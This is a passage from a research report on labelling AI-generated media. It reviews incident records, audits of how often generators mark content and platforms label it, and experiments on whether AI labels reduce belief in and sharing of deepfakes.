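The listener also needs to know who is calling, and detecting AI doesn't settle that, because a genuine colleague may speak through an AI translator or an assistive voice and a human impersonator uses no AI. Comparing the voice with known samples tests identity more directly. A conferencing app could also show whether a participant had signed in with a verified company account. That would have helped Arup's employee more than an "AI" label, unless the fraudsters had stolen the account.

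People are easier to protect from fake still images sent privately, because the recipient has a file to check. In January 2026, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. If the generator had added a watermark and the couple had thought to check the picture, a free detector could have exposed the scam. An encrypted messaging app could run the same check on the phone, without sending the picture to a company's servers.

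### What incident records leave out

All of these collections miss fraud in which nobody notices the AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that many victims never report an attack. It puts the number of victims of deepfake-enabled "pig butchering" (a long investment scam built on a false relationship) at about 1.24 million in 2025. The FBI received 4,356 complaints about AI-related investment fraud that year. The two figures may not cover the same population, but the difference illustrates how uncertain the scale is.

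News-based collections also reflect journalists' preference for some stories over others. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that sensational cases may be over-represented. For example, a scam that clones a grandson's voice may not reach even the local paper, while an AI impersonation of a president makes international news. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor built from news articles that lists about 19,349 incidents and hazards. The OECD reports that incidents are attracting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A rising count can therefore reflect more reporting about AI rather than more misuse.

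No one knows how many harmless uses there are for each harmful one, either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analyses 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and finds no regulator that counts incidents relative to use. As a proxy for usage, the paper takes the number of "stars" given to eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub. Stars reflect developers' interest, and are a poor guide to how many people clone voices on a website.

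A list of incidents also can't include the ones that marking prevented, because someone who abandons a fake when the app would mark it leaves no record. Raza considers a similar argument, that detection research deterred deepfakes in the 2024 elections, and finds little support for it. People rather than detectors identified the main fakes, and platforms' reports don't document detectors being used widely enough to deter deepfakes.

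Marking could still deter people before they publish. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone rather than attack, to limit legal and reputational risks. People with a reputation to protect may well respond to a labelling rule, but this is little evidence about how anonymous fraudsters would respond. The collections also can't yet test the newest rules, because most of their cases predate August 2026, when the EU's and California's marking duties began.

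## Audits of how often AI content is marked and labelled

Researchers and journalists have used two methods to check whether marks and labels appear. Some make AI content and upload it themselves, so they know what mark the file carried, then check whether a label appears. Others collect other people's posts and count the labels on those that look AI-made. The second method comes closer to what viewers see, but seldom shows why a label is missing.

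AI content can lack a label because the generator didn't mark it, the mark was later lost, or the platform didn't read the mark. When a label does appear, it may be where few people will see it.

### Generators that add no mark

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duty applied. They found most of the generators by searching Google and Apple's App Store, and made at least two images with each. One prompt asked for a PhD student, and another for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They checked the image files for metadata, C2PA records and two known watermarks, and read the companies' documentation.

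Nineteen of the 50 generators (38%) added a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their images. Ten services, including ChatGPT and Midjourney, ran on their owner's model, and eight of them added marks. Only 11 of the other 40 did. Many of those 40 are apps built on another company's model, and they often lack the marks that large developers add in their own services. Nine of the 50 put a visible notice in the image, but five of those let users remove it, for instance by paying for a subscription.

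The 38% may be too low, because the researchers could have missed a private watermark that a company hadn't disclosed. The figure also gives an obscure app the same weight as ChatGPT, so the share of AI images with a mark was probably higher.

In September 2026, after the EU duty had begun, Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in the output of nine out of ten popular tools. The exception was Luma, whose files had only a visible watermark. The ten tools are mostly large services, so this result is best compared with the eight out of ten in the earlier study. The difference of one tool is too small to attribute to the law.

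Detectors are further behind. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Midjourney and the voice generator ElevenLabs. Seven companies didn't appear to have one. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. Indicator considered the missing detectors an apparent breach of the new laws, although the EU gave generators already on the market until December to comply.

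### Marks lost before and after upload

People can remove a mark without meaning to. The Decoder, a technology news site, tested videos from OpenAI's Sora. Sora's download button kept the signed record, but right-clicking the video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it.

Platforms also remove provenance records. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made one video with Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the record, and only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real.

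One clip is a small sample, but platforms process uploads automatically, so a platform that strips the record from one ordinary video probably strips it from most. The missing labels are harder to interpret because TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use C2PA records to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images.

Google told The Washington Post that adoption would take time and that C2PA's standard was only one part of its strategy. Andrew Jenks, who chairs C2PA, said that users must be able to find out how content was made, and that the industry had to keep working on ways to make that possible.

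Almost a year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original marks were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect those companies' marks. TikTok had added a new signed record to the files it had labelled, and YouTube had done so for some.

A post can still be labelled if its file loses the record on upload, because the platform can read the record when the file arrives and label the post before publishing a copy without the record. The loss matters more when someone downloads that copy and posts it elsewhere, because the next platform may have only a watermark to check.

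### Marks that platforms do not read

In the first of its two audits of platforms, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

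Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings, and said labelling was a work in progress. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind the C2PA standard, acknowledged that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally, which leaves viewers without the information.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues prompted their ten tools for realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the 17 files from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours.

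| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two columns come from different tools and very different sample sizes, so small changes mean little, but Instagram's rise looks real. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used in March. That would have been extremely unlikely if Instagram were still labelling only 14% of such files. Every other platform in Indicator's audits had already improved between October and March.

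Excluding Luma's files, which had no machine-readable mark, raises the overall labelling rate in September from 61% to 65% (34 of 52 uploads). So about a third of the uploads with marks still appeared without a label.

Many of these labelling failures come from incompatible formats. IPTC explains that in March Pinterest recognised C2PA records from OpenAI but not from Google, because the two companies used different versions of the standard. LinkedIn read C2PA records and ignored IPTC's own metadata field, while Instagram did the reverse. IPTC recommends that generators write both, which would take little effort and would have prevented many of the failures.

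Labelling was still uneven in September. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini, but only one of seven uploads from the video and image generator Kling got a label. TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files, and YouTube did not label OpenAI's video, although YouTube had labelled all of OpenAI's content in March.

These rates may already be out of date. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X is testing automatic detection and labelling of AI posts. In December, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram was giving creators more of the responsibility for labelling AI content.

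None of the earlier audits that Rijsbosch and colleagues review covers platforms inside China, such as Douyin or WeChat. China has required platforms to check uploads for marks since September 2025, so an audit there would show whether requiring these checks leads to more labels than encouraging them, as the EU does.

### Labels that few people see

In The Washington Post's test, YouTube put its disclosure inside the video's description, which viewers had to click to open. The disclosure called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. An auditor could reasonably count this as a label or as a failure, and that choice changes the platform's score.

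Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts in August 2026 and measured how many of the AI labels were hidden. TikTok and X showed all their labels directly on the post. On YouTube 82% of labels were directly visible, and on Instagram only 60%, with the rest in the description. Instagram's 82% in the upload test is therefore less impressive, because it counts any label the platform applied, whether or not it was directly visible.

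In June 2025, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* that Instagram's AI labels didn't appear on its website. By August 2026, the labels did appear there. Stanusch and colleagues also criticised TikTok for accepting a hashtag as disclosure, since the app may cut off a long list of hashtags until the viewer expands it.

Marks inside the picture can be just as easy to miss. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 31 posts with a visible sign of AI use in the image or video itself, but in 14 of them the only sign was a small Gemini symbol in the bottom right corner, which tells viewers nothing if they don't know it. None of the audits recorded whether anyone noticed a label, so a platform could score 100% by labelling everything prominently without changing what any viewer believed.

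### Labels on other people's posts

Posts by real users have usually been labelled less often than the test uploads of late 2026. Stanusch and colleagues at the research group AI Forensics looked at the top 30 results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. About half of the AI content on TikTok had a label. On Instagram they found only 13 AI posts, of which three (23%) had a label.

For *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, AI Forensics followed 354 TikTok accounts that mass-produced AI content. The accounts had published 43,000 posts, mostly made with AI, and 55% of the AI content had no label. TikTok itself had labelled less than 1.4%, so most of the labels depended on creators.

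The share of labels applied by platforms seems to have grown since then. In the August 2026 data from Rijsbosch and colleagues, creators had applied only 37% of TikTok's AI labels. YouTube's labelling rate also rose sharply for videos posted from July 2026, shortly after the company introduced a new detection system. YouTube lets creators remove a label that this system adds, but not one based on stronger evidence such as a signed record. Allowing removal seems a sensible way to limit the damage from false alarms, though it also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels.

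Misleading AI content is labelled less often than AI content in general. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), fact-checkers reviewed posts from October 2025 on six platforms in four EU countries. The researchers weighted the sample by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be included as one with 10,000. Only 16.5% of the misinformation with AI-made images or video had a visible label from the platform or the creator.

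One unlabelled example was a YouTube video in which "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated woman in a white coat, said that honey raises testosterone in humans. The video had 61,700 views. A label would have been useful because viewers' trust depends on the doctor being real.

Rijsbosch and colleagues focused on deepfakes, which EU law treats as the content most in need of labels. They drew 500 posts from their larger set, and at least two researchers judged each one against the Commission's definition of a deepfake. Among posts found with search terms such as "war", "migrants" and "Trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few posts, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 47%. Of the deepfakes in the full sample with available view counts, half had at least 160,000 views.

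The researchers could count only the fakes they recognised. Five posts they had classed as genuine or unclear turned out to have a platform's AI label. They probably missed other convincing fakes that had no label, which are the ones where viewers would most need one.

The sample also excludes posts that platforms had already taken down. Deleted fakes don't need labels, so the 33% figure understates what platforms do about deepfakes overall. Rijsbosch and colleagues tried to check this in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, but the database has no filter for labelling. Instagram did provide usable figures on content it had tagged as synthetic media, 99.97% of which it had removed or demoted.

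Advertisements seem to be the least labelled of all. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software. Resemble AI flagged about one in 11 Facebook and Instagram advertising files as containing AI media, which implies a total of roughly 37,000 files. The files came from 509 established brands, which have good reason to fear a fine. If the software wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine files, about 1,000 of the 3,379 would be false alarms, but two disclosures among the remaining 2,300 or so would still be very few. Not every AI-assisted advertisement legally needs a label, but Resemble AI judged that 70% of the flagged media was meant to look real.

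### Why the rates cannot simply be multiplied

It is tempting to combine these audits into a single estimate of how much AI content reaches viewers with a label. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 60% of AI items come from tools that add marks, half of those marks survive, and platforms display a label on half of the items with surviving marks. The share that reaches viewers with a label is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15%. Of 100 items:

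- 40 never had a mark.
- 30 had one and lost it.
- 15 kept it, but the platform showed no label.
- 15 have a label.

In this example, making every generator add marks would raise the total only to 25%, because the other two losses would remain.

The study of 50 generators gives 38% for the first step, and the September uploads give 65% for the last. Platforms can read a signed record before they strip it, which explains how they labelled most of the September files even though the Washington Post's test suggests a middle figure of zero for signed records, which would make the whole product zero. If the middle figure is set to one for files that go straight from the generator to the platform, the result is 0.38 × 0.65, or about 25%.

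But that 25% doesn't describe any real body of content, because it combines a share of generators in 2025 (38%) with a share of uploads in September 2026 (65%), and those uploads came mostly from large services. The researchers also posted untouched files, whereas other people crop, edit and screenshot theirs. The calculation also leaves out labels added through creators' own declarations and platforms' detectors. Two of Luma's seven uploads got labels despite having no machine-readable mark.

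Even perfectly matched averages could mislead. If 30 of the 60 marked items in the illustration keep their marks, and 30 have marks in a format the platform can read, the platform could label all 30 if these are the same items, or none if they are all different. Multiplying the averages gives 15, which is right only if survival and readability are unrelated. They may well be related, because a company that takes trouble over its marks is likely to use both a robust watermark and a widely supported record.

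Direct counts of labels on real posts avoid this problem because they measure the outcome of the whole chain. The 16.5% from Science Feedback and the 33% from Rijsbosch and colleagues are therefore better guides than any product of separate rates. The two figures cover different content almost a year apart, so the difference between them doesn't show that labelling doubled.

### People who avoid marks on purpose

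In all the upload tests, the auditors acted like users who don't mind a label. They chose well-known generators, left the files unaltered and posted them with ordinary settings. Even then, the system often failed to label the content.

Counts of real posts include people who want to deceive, but can't identify them. A video of an invented explosion may be unlabelled because someone stripped the watermark, because a hobbyist's app never added one, or because the platform ignored a valid provenance record. Rijsbosch and colleagues found higher labelling rates among posts with AI-related search terms than among posts about risky subjects. They suggest that people who openly mention AI may be more willing to declare it and less likely to remove the marks. The platforms' software may also have responded to the captions, and the data can't separate these explanations.

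Auditors could learn more by uploading each file untouched, as a screenshot, and after a pass through a watermark remover, along with files from an open model with marking switched off. Comparing how often each kind of upload is labelled would show how much protection remains against people who try to evade labelling. It wouldn't show how many people do so, which determines whether better labelling by platforms would reach many of the fakes that the laws were written for.

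## Experiments on whether labels stop people being deceived

Transparency rules assume that people who read an AI label will believe the content less and be less likely to share it. Researchers test this by randomly assigning people to see the same post with or without a label, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the label. Most of these experiments find that labels lower belief slightly, including belief in true content.

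### Two experiments with false AI images

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of label wordings. It reports two online experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Every post in the experiments contained an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One post implied that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest in New York, and another that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. The first experiment, in October 2023, had 3,223 participants and used 14 posts. The second, two months later, had 4,356 participants and used 29 posts.

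Each person went through the same steps:

1. They saw one post, either without a label or with a small banner below the image.
2. They said how likely they were to share it, like it, comment on it or look for more information.
3. They answered unrelated questions, for example about their emotions or values, which drew their attention away from the post.
4. They said how far they believed the post's main claim. In the second experiment they also rated the image's credibility.
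5. If they had seen a label, they rated how informative it was.

Wittenberg and colleagues report the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 standard deviations means the average person who saw the label believed the claim about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of the unlabelled group. A fall of 0.34 corresponds to about the 37th percentile, and no effect to the 50th.

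| Experiment | Label wording | Fall in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| First | "generated using artificial intelligence" | 0.14 |
| First | "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" | 0.27 |
| First | "False", with a mention of fact-checkers | 0.23 |
| Second | "generated using artificial intelligence" | About 0.23 |
| Second | "could mislead people" | About 0.21 |
| Second | Both of the above | 0.34 |

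The two approximate figures follow from the averages and combined effects that Wittenberg and colleagues report.

In the first experiment, the "manipulated" wording reduced belief significantly more than the plain AI label, but the difference between the AI label and "False" could have been due to chance. In the second, the AI wording alone worked about as well as the warning that the image could mislead. A label combining the two had the largest effect, though it was smaller than their separate effects added together. So these results don't show that a harm label always lowers belief more than a process label.

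The plain AI label had no clear effect on people's intention to share. The estimated fall was 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.08) and 0.07 in the second, so a small fall is possible but a large one is unlikely. The other labels in the first experiment made people less willing to share. In the second, the effects on sharing and liking were generally smaller, and many were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

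People share posts for reasons other than believing them. Someone who learns that Biden didn't become a Buddhist may still share the picture because it's funny. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* reports a similar experimental result, in which labels made AI videos seem less authentic but didn't directly change trust or the intention to share.

### Less belief in true content

Wittenberg and colleagues tested only false claims, so any fall in belief was an improvement. Experiments that also include true claims can show whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones.

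Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In their first experiment, half of the 16 headlines were true, and ChatGPT wrote a version of each from the full article. Labelling the AI versions lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. Intended sharing fell by 0.12 points, which could have been chance. The effect was about the same for true and false headlines, and for human-written headlines mislabelled as AI-generated. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals.

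Altay and Gilardi's second experiment explains part of this. Some people read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved the style. Others read that AI had written a first draft, or that it had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings only among people who were told AI had done everything or were given no explanation. Without an explanation, most people apparently assume AI did everything. A newspaper that uses AI only to tidy its prose could therefore lose credibility unless the label makes clear how little AI did.

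The pattern is similar for images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 social media posts, which combined true and false claims with AI-made and human-made images. One post falsely claimed that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England. Another paired an AI image with the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in a television series.

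The researchers considered three ways labels might work. People might examine every post more carefully once they knew labels existed. They might examine only the labelled posts more carefully. Or they might take the label as a sign that the claim was false, without examining the post.

The results fitted the third explanation best. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images were labelled and 82.1% when they weren't. But the labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images.

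Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured people's overall ability to tell true claims from false ones with the formula d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of true claims a person believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A score of zero means guessing. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so people did slightly worse with labels, partly because the labels also affected their judgments of unlabelled posts. The difference is only just statistically significant. Even so, about 76% of those who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms.

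In other experiments, labels also made people less likely to believe true content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with a total of 11,044 people. Labels on AI images made people less likely to believe political news posts, and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true. In a 2026 experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that AI labels made correct science posts seem less credible.

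Labels do more harm when more of the labelled content is true. Suppose 100 people each see 100 labelled posts, ten of them false, and the label lowers belief in every post by three percentage points. It would prevent 30 false beliefs and 270 true ones. That could still be worthwhile, because doubting a true story about Lady Gaga does no harm, while believing a false one about a migrant mob could lead to violence. But the EU's rules also apply to many ordinary, accurate items, and making people doubt those only does harm.

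### Opinions move less than judgments of accuracy

Most label experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, who may differ from the general public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead used a probability sample, drawn at random from a list of addresses. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page designed to look like BBC News. For about half of them, the page ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the article.

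The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in learning about the policy. Support for basic income hardly changed, and people became no more worried about online misinformation in general.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans. AI-written messages about public policies were as persuasive with an AI label as without one.

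This makes sense if people judge an argument by its reasons, which are the same whether or not AI wrote it. Labels therefore offer little protection against AI-written propaganda that relies on argument or selective facts, even though the EU's list of risks includes manipulation at scale. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, a policy brief on this research, suggests that governments also consider media literacy education and ways to reduce the reach of AI content.

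### Likes on TikTok

All of these results rely on survey answers. The best evidence about real behaviour comes from *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024), which compared how audiences responded to TikTok posts before and after the platform made disclosure compulsory. It analysed 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts and found that posts with a disclosure received 7% to 8% fewer likes, according to Science Says' summary, *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*.

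TikTok didn't assign the disclosures at random, so the posts that carried them may have differed in other ways. But the researchers also ran eight experiments, and the effect was in the same direction. Carney and colleagues attribute the fall to people feeling less connected to a creator who uses AI, partly because they think the creator made less effort. They conclude that worries about quality and a general dislike of AI don't explain it.

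Under that explanation, someone who stops liking a dancer's videos because they took less work to make hasn't been saved from deception. An anonymous account that posts a fake explosion has no such bond with its audience, so labelling its posts might not cause the same fall.

In two experiments with 325 and 371 participants, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer showed people Instagram profiles with different labels (*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2026). In Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Wessel says the AI labels reduced engagement even though the content was identical, and reduced it less if they said AI had only enhanced the content. The effect was strongest for emotional posts. However, Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes research on short videos in which disclosure could increase engagement while making the content seem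 worse.

If labels usually reduce the number of likes a post gets, honest creators have a reason not to declare their use of AI. This could weaken the labelling system, since many labels depend on creators' declarations.

These experiments don't show whether labels slow the spread of a deceptive post. A platform could find out by hiding labels from a random group of viewers and comparing how often people with and without labels shared the posts. The platform would need to exclude dangerous fakes, but it could measure actual sharing among people scrolling as usual.

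### Labels about origin and labels about harm

Most of these rules are meant to prevent harm that comes from people believing something false. A process label, which indicates only a post's origin, is evidence that the post is false only if false posts carry the label more often than true ones.

Among AI posts, those with labels may be less likely to be deceptive than those without. Suppose that 10 out of 100 AI posts are deceptive, and that 60% of the honest posts and 30% of the deceptive ones have a label. Labels would then appear on 54 honest posts and three deceptive ones, so a viewer who treated the label as a warning of deception would be wrong about 54 of the 57 labelled posts. About 5% of the labelled posts would be deceptive, compared with 16% of the unlabelled ones.

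These numbers are invented, but deceptive posts are probably labelled less often. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a platform label or another visible disclosure on 58% of the AI posts they identified. For AI posts found with search terms about risky subjects, it was only 20% to 50%, depending on the platform. Not all of those posts were deceptive, so this is only indirect evidence.

Process labels are still useful because software can add them to millions of posts without understanding the captions, and nobody has to decide what is true. In the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, people also rated the AI label much higher than the "could mislead people" label for helping them understand how the image was made. The researchers add that a label with little effect on sharing may be desirable if the aim is only to inform. Most AI pictures are harmless, and their makers shouldn't lose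 an audience because of a label.

Harm labels, such as "False", target the damage more directly than AI labels do. In the headline experiments, marking false headlines "False" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 9.33% of the scale, compared with 2.66% for the AI label. Altay and Gilardi, who ran the experiments, recommend labelling false AI content as false. A harm label can also go on a genuine photograph with a false caption, which no AI label would cover.

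Somebody has to check each claim before a platform can add a harm label such as "False", and a fake can reach most of its audience first. A mistaken "False" label on an accurate report also does more damage than a mistaken "AI" label, because people take "False" more seriously. A platform could avoid some of these problems by adding process labels such as "AI" automatically and reserving harm labels for posts that its reviewers or outside fact-checkers have examined.

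Which of the two kinds a label belongs to also depends on its wording. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which people understood "AI Generated" as a description of how content was made, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. A platform that labelled a harmless edit "manipulated" would in effect accuse its maker of deception. The EU's "modified" icon sounds more neutral, but may be a weaker warning as a result.

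China's "suspected" notice may also make people avoid the posts it appears on. Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, showed 760 people simulated feeds from TikTok and Bilibili, a Chinese video site. People were more likely to avoid posts with ambiguous labels, which suggested that AI might be involved, than posts with a clear label or no label. The researchers think people were uncomfortable seeing a realistic video beside a warning that it may not be real. Avoidance would protect people from fakes, but would also keep them away from genuine videos that a detector had wrongly flagged. A more confident notice might reduce avoidance, but would be misleading when the platform isn't sure.

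Adding detail to process labels may not make them more useful. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three levels of detail with 105 people. More detail made the labels seem more transparent but didn't change how people engaged with the images. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues that labels should tell audiences whether a change matters to them, as well as what was done technically. That would help with the trivial edits that now receive the same notice as serious ones, but a person or a program would have to decide which changes matter, which is much of the difficulty with harm labels.

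### How far the results apply

Participants had to look at each post to answer questions about it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also explained the labels beforehand and asked people to find false claims, which is not how most people use Instagram. Even in a survey, some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they hadn't noticed the label at first. If only half of viewers notice a label that lowers belief by 0.14 standard deviations, the average fall is 0.07. If only half of the relevant posts are also labelled, the average fall across all of them is 0.035.

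People's stated intentions also don't always match their behaviour. They may tell a researcher that they wouldn't share a suspicious post, then share it when it supports their side. A fake video can also still influence people who accept that it isn't real.

Participants in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues each saw one post and answered questions about it in the same survey. Regular users may see AI labels every day, and repetition could make them easier to ignore. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that familiarity with AI weakens the labels' effect. They gave half of their participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. Their figures imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and about 0.08 among those who had. Many more people have used AI since mid-2024, so the effect on perceived accuracy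 may already be smaller.

The age of the images could have the opposite effect. Wittenberg and colleagues used pictures that had circulated by 2023, including one made with version 4 of the image generator Midjourney. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people rejected 82.1% of the false claims with AI images even without a label, which left little room for improvement. A label could make more difference to a fake that most viewers would otherwise believe.

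## Experiments and cases where people know the content is synthetic

A label prevents harm by correcting a viewer's mistaken belief that an AI-made video is a recording of a real event. If viewers already know the video is artificial, the label adds no information, and any harm that remains must have another cause.

Content is *openly synthetic* if its maker discloses the use of AI or if the audience can tell without being told. Experiments suggest that flagged deepfakes still influence people, and sexual deepfakes hurt the people they depict whether or not viewers think they are real. The EU's definition of a deepfake leaves out much openly synthetic content, which would make sense if content had to fool someone to influence or hurt people.

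### A confession that viewers knew was fake

*Continued influence* is psychologists' term for the effect information has on people's judgment after they have been told it is false. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether deepfakes have this effect. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, and made their own videos so that nobody could have seen them before.

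The first two experiments, with Americans, went like this:

1. Participants read a short introduction to John Carter, an invented local government official.
2. Some then read a warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with an explanation of the term.
3. They watched a 60-second clip, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which Carter admitted taking a bribe.
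4. They rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with zero meaning "impossible to say".
5. They rated whether the video was a deepfake, and explained both answers in their own words.

A control group watched a real video of the same scene, in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. This group had no evidence about the bribe, so their ratings approximate those of someone who completely disregarded the confession.

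The third experiment took place in the UK and used an invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, who confessed to eating meat. It had no control video.

| Average guilt rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real confession, no warning | Not tested | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Fake confession, specific warning | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Warned viewers who thought the video was fake | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
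| Control video | −0.40 | −0.29 | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the fake confession scored 2.14 without the warning, which was 2.43 points above the control video. The warning cut that gap by about 63%, to 0.91 points.

The third row of the table matters most for labelling rules because it covers viewers who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers thought the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on its content to conclude that Carter was guilty. As a group, the 75 warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did.

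The group who "thought the video was fake" seems to include people who answered only "maybe yes", and they could reasonably remain a little suspicious of the man in it. Clark and Lewandowsky also excluded people who couldn't answer a question about the video's content, such as where Carter said the money was hidden. This is a sensible attention check, but it could also have removed people who stopped listening because the warning made them think the video was worthless.

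Clark and Lewandowsky themselves raise a more basic problem, which is that Carter doesn't exist and so can be guilty or innocent only within the story. Some participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot, as film viewers consider a character a murderer while knowing that no one has died. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule out that this partly explains the effect, although nobody's written answers showed any confusion about it. The effect might be smaller for a real official whom viewers already knew something about.

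Some people in the second experiment read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. The warning didn't make them more likely to think the video was fake, but it lowered their guilt rating to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered the rating for the real confession. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings because these could make people cynical about all video.

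### Discrediting the witness as well

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, August 2026) is a follow-up by a larger team that included Clark and Lewandowsky. The team ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a podcast in which a woman said she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, driving the car. A control group saw no video.

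In both experiments, a warning that the video was a deepfake and "likely to be false" lowered guilt ratings, but the ratings stayed well above the control group's. The researchers also asked whether a warning works better when the witness seems less trustworthy.

In the first experiment, the witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. British participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable and gave Whittaker higher guilt ratings after watching it. Based on earlier research on accent bias, Spearing and colleagues had expected participants to trust the Indian accent less. The researchers suspect that people notice the flaws in artificial speech more easily in a familiar accent.

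In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Attacking her character lowered the guilt ratings, but the warning then made less difference. The warning accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings when the witness was a doctor and about 1% when she was a fraudster, presumably because fewer people believed the fraudster to begin with. Together, the warning and the attack on her character removed only about half the effect of the doctor's accusation without a warning.

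Spearing and colleagues offer an explanation based on how people make sense of events. Someone who learns that the accusation is worthless still wants to know who was driving, and Whittaker's is the only name they have. If this is right, a correction should work better when it supplies another account of what happened, which an "AI" label can't do.

The warning in these experiments was also much harder to miss than most platform labels, because it appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video began. A small icon in the corner of a busy feed would probably have less effect.

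### Damage to real politicians

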